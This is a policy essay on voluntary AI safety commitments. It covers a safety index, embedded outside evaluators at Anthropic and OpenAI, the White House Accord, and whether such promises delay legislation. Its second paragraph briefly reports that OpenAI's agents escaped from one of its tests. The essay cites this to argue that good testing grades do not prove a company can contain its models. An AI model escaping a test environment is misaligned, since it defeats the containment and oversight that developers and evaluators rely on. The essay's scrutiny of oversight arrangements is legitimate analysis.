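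Disclosure still strongly influences these grades, because 10 of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and some of its reviewers have taken strong public positions on the danger, so a panel with more sceptics might have graded differently. Each reviewer chose their own weights. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

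The index may also be a poor guide to which company will have an accident. OpenAI scored highest for risk assessment because it tested its models broadly and worked with outside testers. The reviewers considered evidence up to 3 June, and in July OpenAI's agents escaped from one of its tests. This is only one case, and wider testing creates more chances for a test to go wrong. But a good grade for running tests doesn't show that a company can contain the models it tests.

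### Have companies kept the promises of autumn 2026?

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will give outside evaluators employee-like access | METR has worked there and published its findings | Largely |
| OpenAI will do the same | Four organisations have narrower access | Partly |
| The Accord's signatories will each form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor | Due on 31 December | Not due yet |
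| They will have minimum standards for internal controls | Due on 31 January 2027 | Not due yet |
| Anthropic will delay pretraining its next model until January | The delay is still running | Too early to tell |

Anthropic has the best record so far. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that METR's team had started to receive employee-like access, and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. For the November report, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free.

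The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants to slow the race, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It has also been willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence.

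OpenAI has done less than Altman promised on 12 September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot, so neither had finished by early December. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

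OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The terms also include some protections. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may ease Karpf's worry that evaluators will want jobs at the company they assess.

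Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this pilot plausibly satisfies the Accord but not Altman's earlier promise. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting the Accord and didn't mention that promise. A company that has made two promises can announce that it has kept the weaker one and hope that people forget the other.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House and the companies agreed on dates, so no signatory had missed one by early December. The dates are an improvement, but as Stan pointed out, there is still no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by hiring one on 31 December, and still not complete an audit in 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House task force that negotiated the dates had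 also told companies in October to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Accord has no penalty to back up that warning.

### Four agreements compared

| Agreement | Same reading? | Anything given up? | Can outsiders check? | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Singapore Consensus, a scientific statement | Mostly, because the topics are broad | Very little | They can see what research appears, but there are no targets | Probably, because it costs so little to keep |
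| *Pacing the Frontier*, an employee letter | No, signatories meant different things by slowing down | Some risk to reputations and careers | They can see whether the government acts, but signatories promised nothing themselves | Names stay public, but employers aren't bound |
| The White House Accord, a company accord | Doubtful for "independent" and "auditor" | Fees and staff time, but no delay | They can see whether a company hires an auditor, but not necessarily what the auditor finds | Doubtful, with no law or penalty behind it |
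| The US–China incident channel, an agreement between states | Unknown, without a shared definition of an incident | Little until a government has to admit something embarrassing | Hardly, if alerts stay secret | Untested in a crisis |

None of the four passes every test, but it would be unfair to fault the scientists and employees for this, because they didn't promise to change their own conduct. The failures count more against the Accord and the incident channel, though both could easily improve. Each company could publish its auditor's name, the questions the auditor may ask, and a list of what the auditor couldn't see. The two governments could publish how many alerts they exchange each year without revealing the details.

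Outside checks are weakest for agreements between states. Tewari and Hickok point out in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (2026) that no independent international institution has the mandate or capacity to judge whether governments and companies are keeping their commitments on AI safety. Until one exists, each government has to rely mainly on its own intelligence services and on what the other side chooses to reveal.

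### Do voluntary promises delay laws?

Critics of voluntary promises fear that they give politicians a reason to wait, because a signing ceremony at the White House can look like the action the public wants after a serious incident. Görgen argues that the Accord turned self-regulation into state policy, with no public authority to receive the auditors' reports. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would help define how companies report incidents. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, objects on competitive grounds that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them".

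American privacy law is a discouraging example. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission advised against a law on online privacy because it thought companies were making progress by themselves. A year later it found that only about a fifth of a random sample of websites followed its basic principles even partly, and it asked Congress for a law. Congress still hadn't passed a general one 25 years later. Opponents might have blocked a bill in 1999 too, but the commission let a year of public attention pass while it waited for companies to improve. The same thing could happen faster with AI companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting alternative.

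Defenders reply that legislators need something to copy. Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and California now requires large developers to publish one and follow it. Embedded evaluators may also become a legal requirement. In December 2026, less than three months after the companies promised to admit them, members of Congress published a draft SAFE AI Act that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let a federal body require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the strongest of three serious bills. The bill's drafters can learn from the pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI which terms cause trouble, such as lists of approved employees.

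A law that copies an existing practice can also copy its faults. A legal duty to follow a company's framework doesn't add much if the framework is as vague as many of those Stelling and colleagues assessed. Legislators should therefore copy the practice but set the thresholds and define the evaluators' rights themselves.

The Accord hasn't stopped members of Congress from writing bills, though none of the three has passed, and we can't tell whether they would have moved faster without it. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in January 2027, most of its provisions would not apply until mid-2028, because the draft allows 18 months before they take effect. People who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 would have to rely on voluntary measures and emergency powers until then, so they have good reason to want both the promises and the law.

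The companies' lobbying will be some of the best evidence of whether their promises are a step towards law or a substitute for it. According to Görgen, Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader the day before the Accord. The Future of Life Institute found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' positions on legislation. If a company promises evaluators employee-like access and then lobbies against a law that would require it, we should assume that the company wants to be able to withdraw that access.
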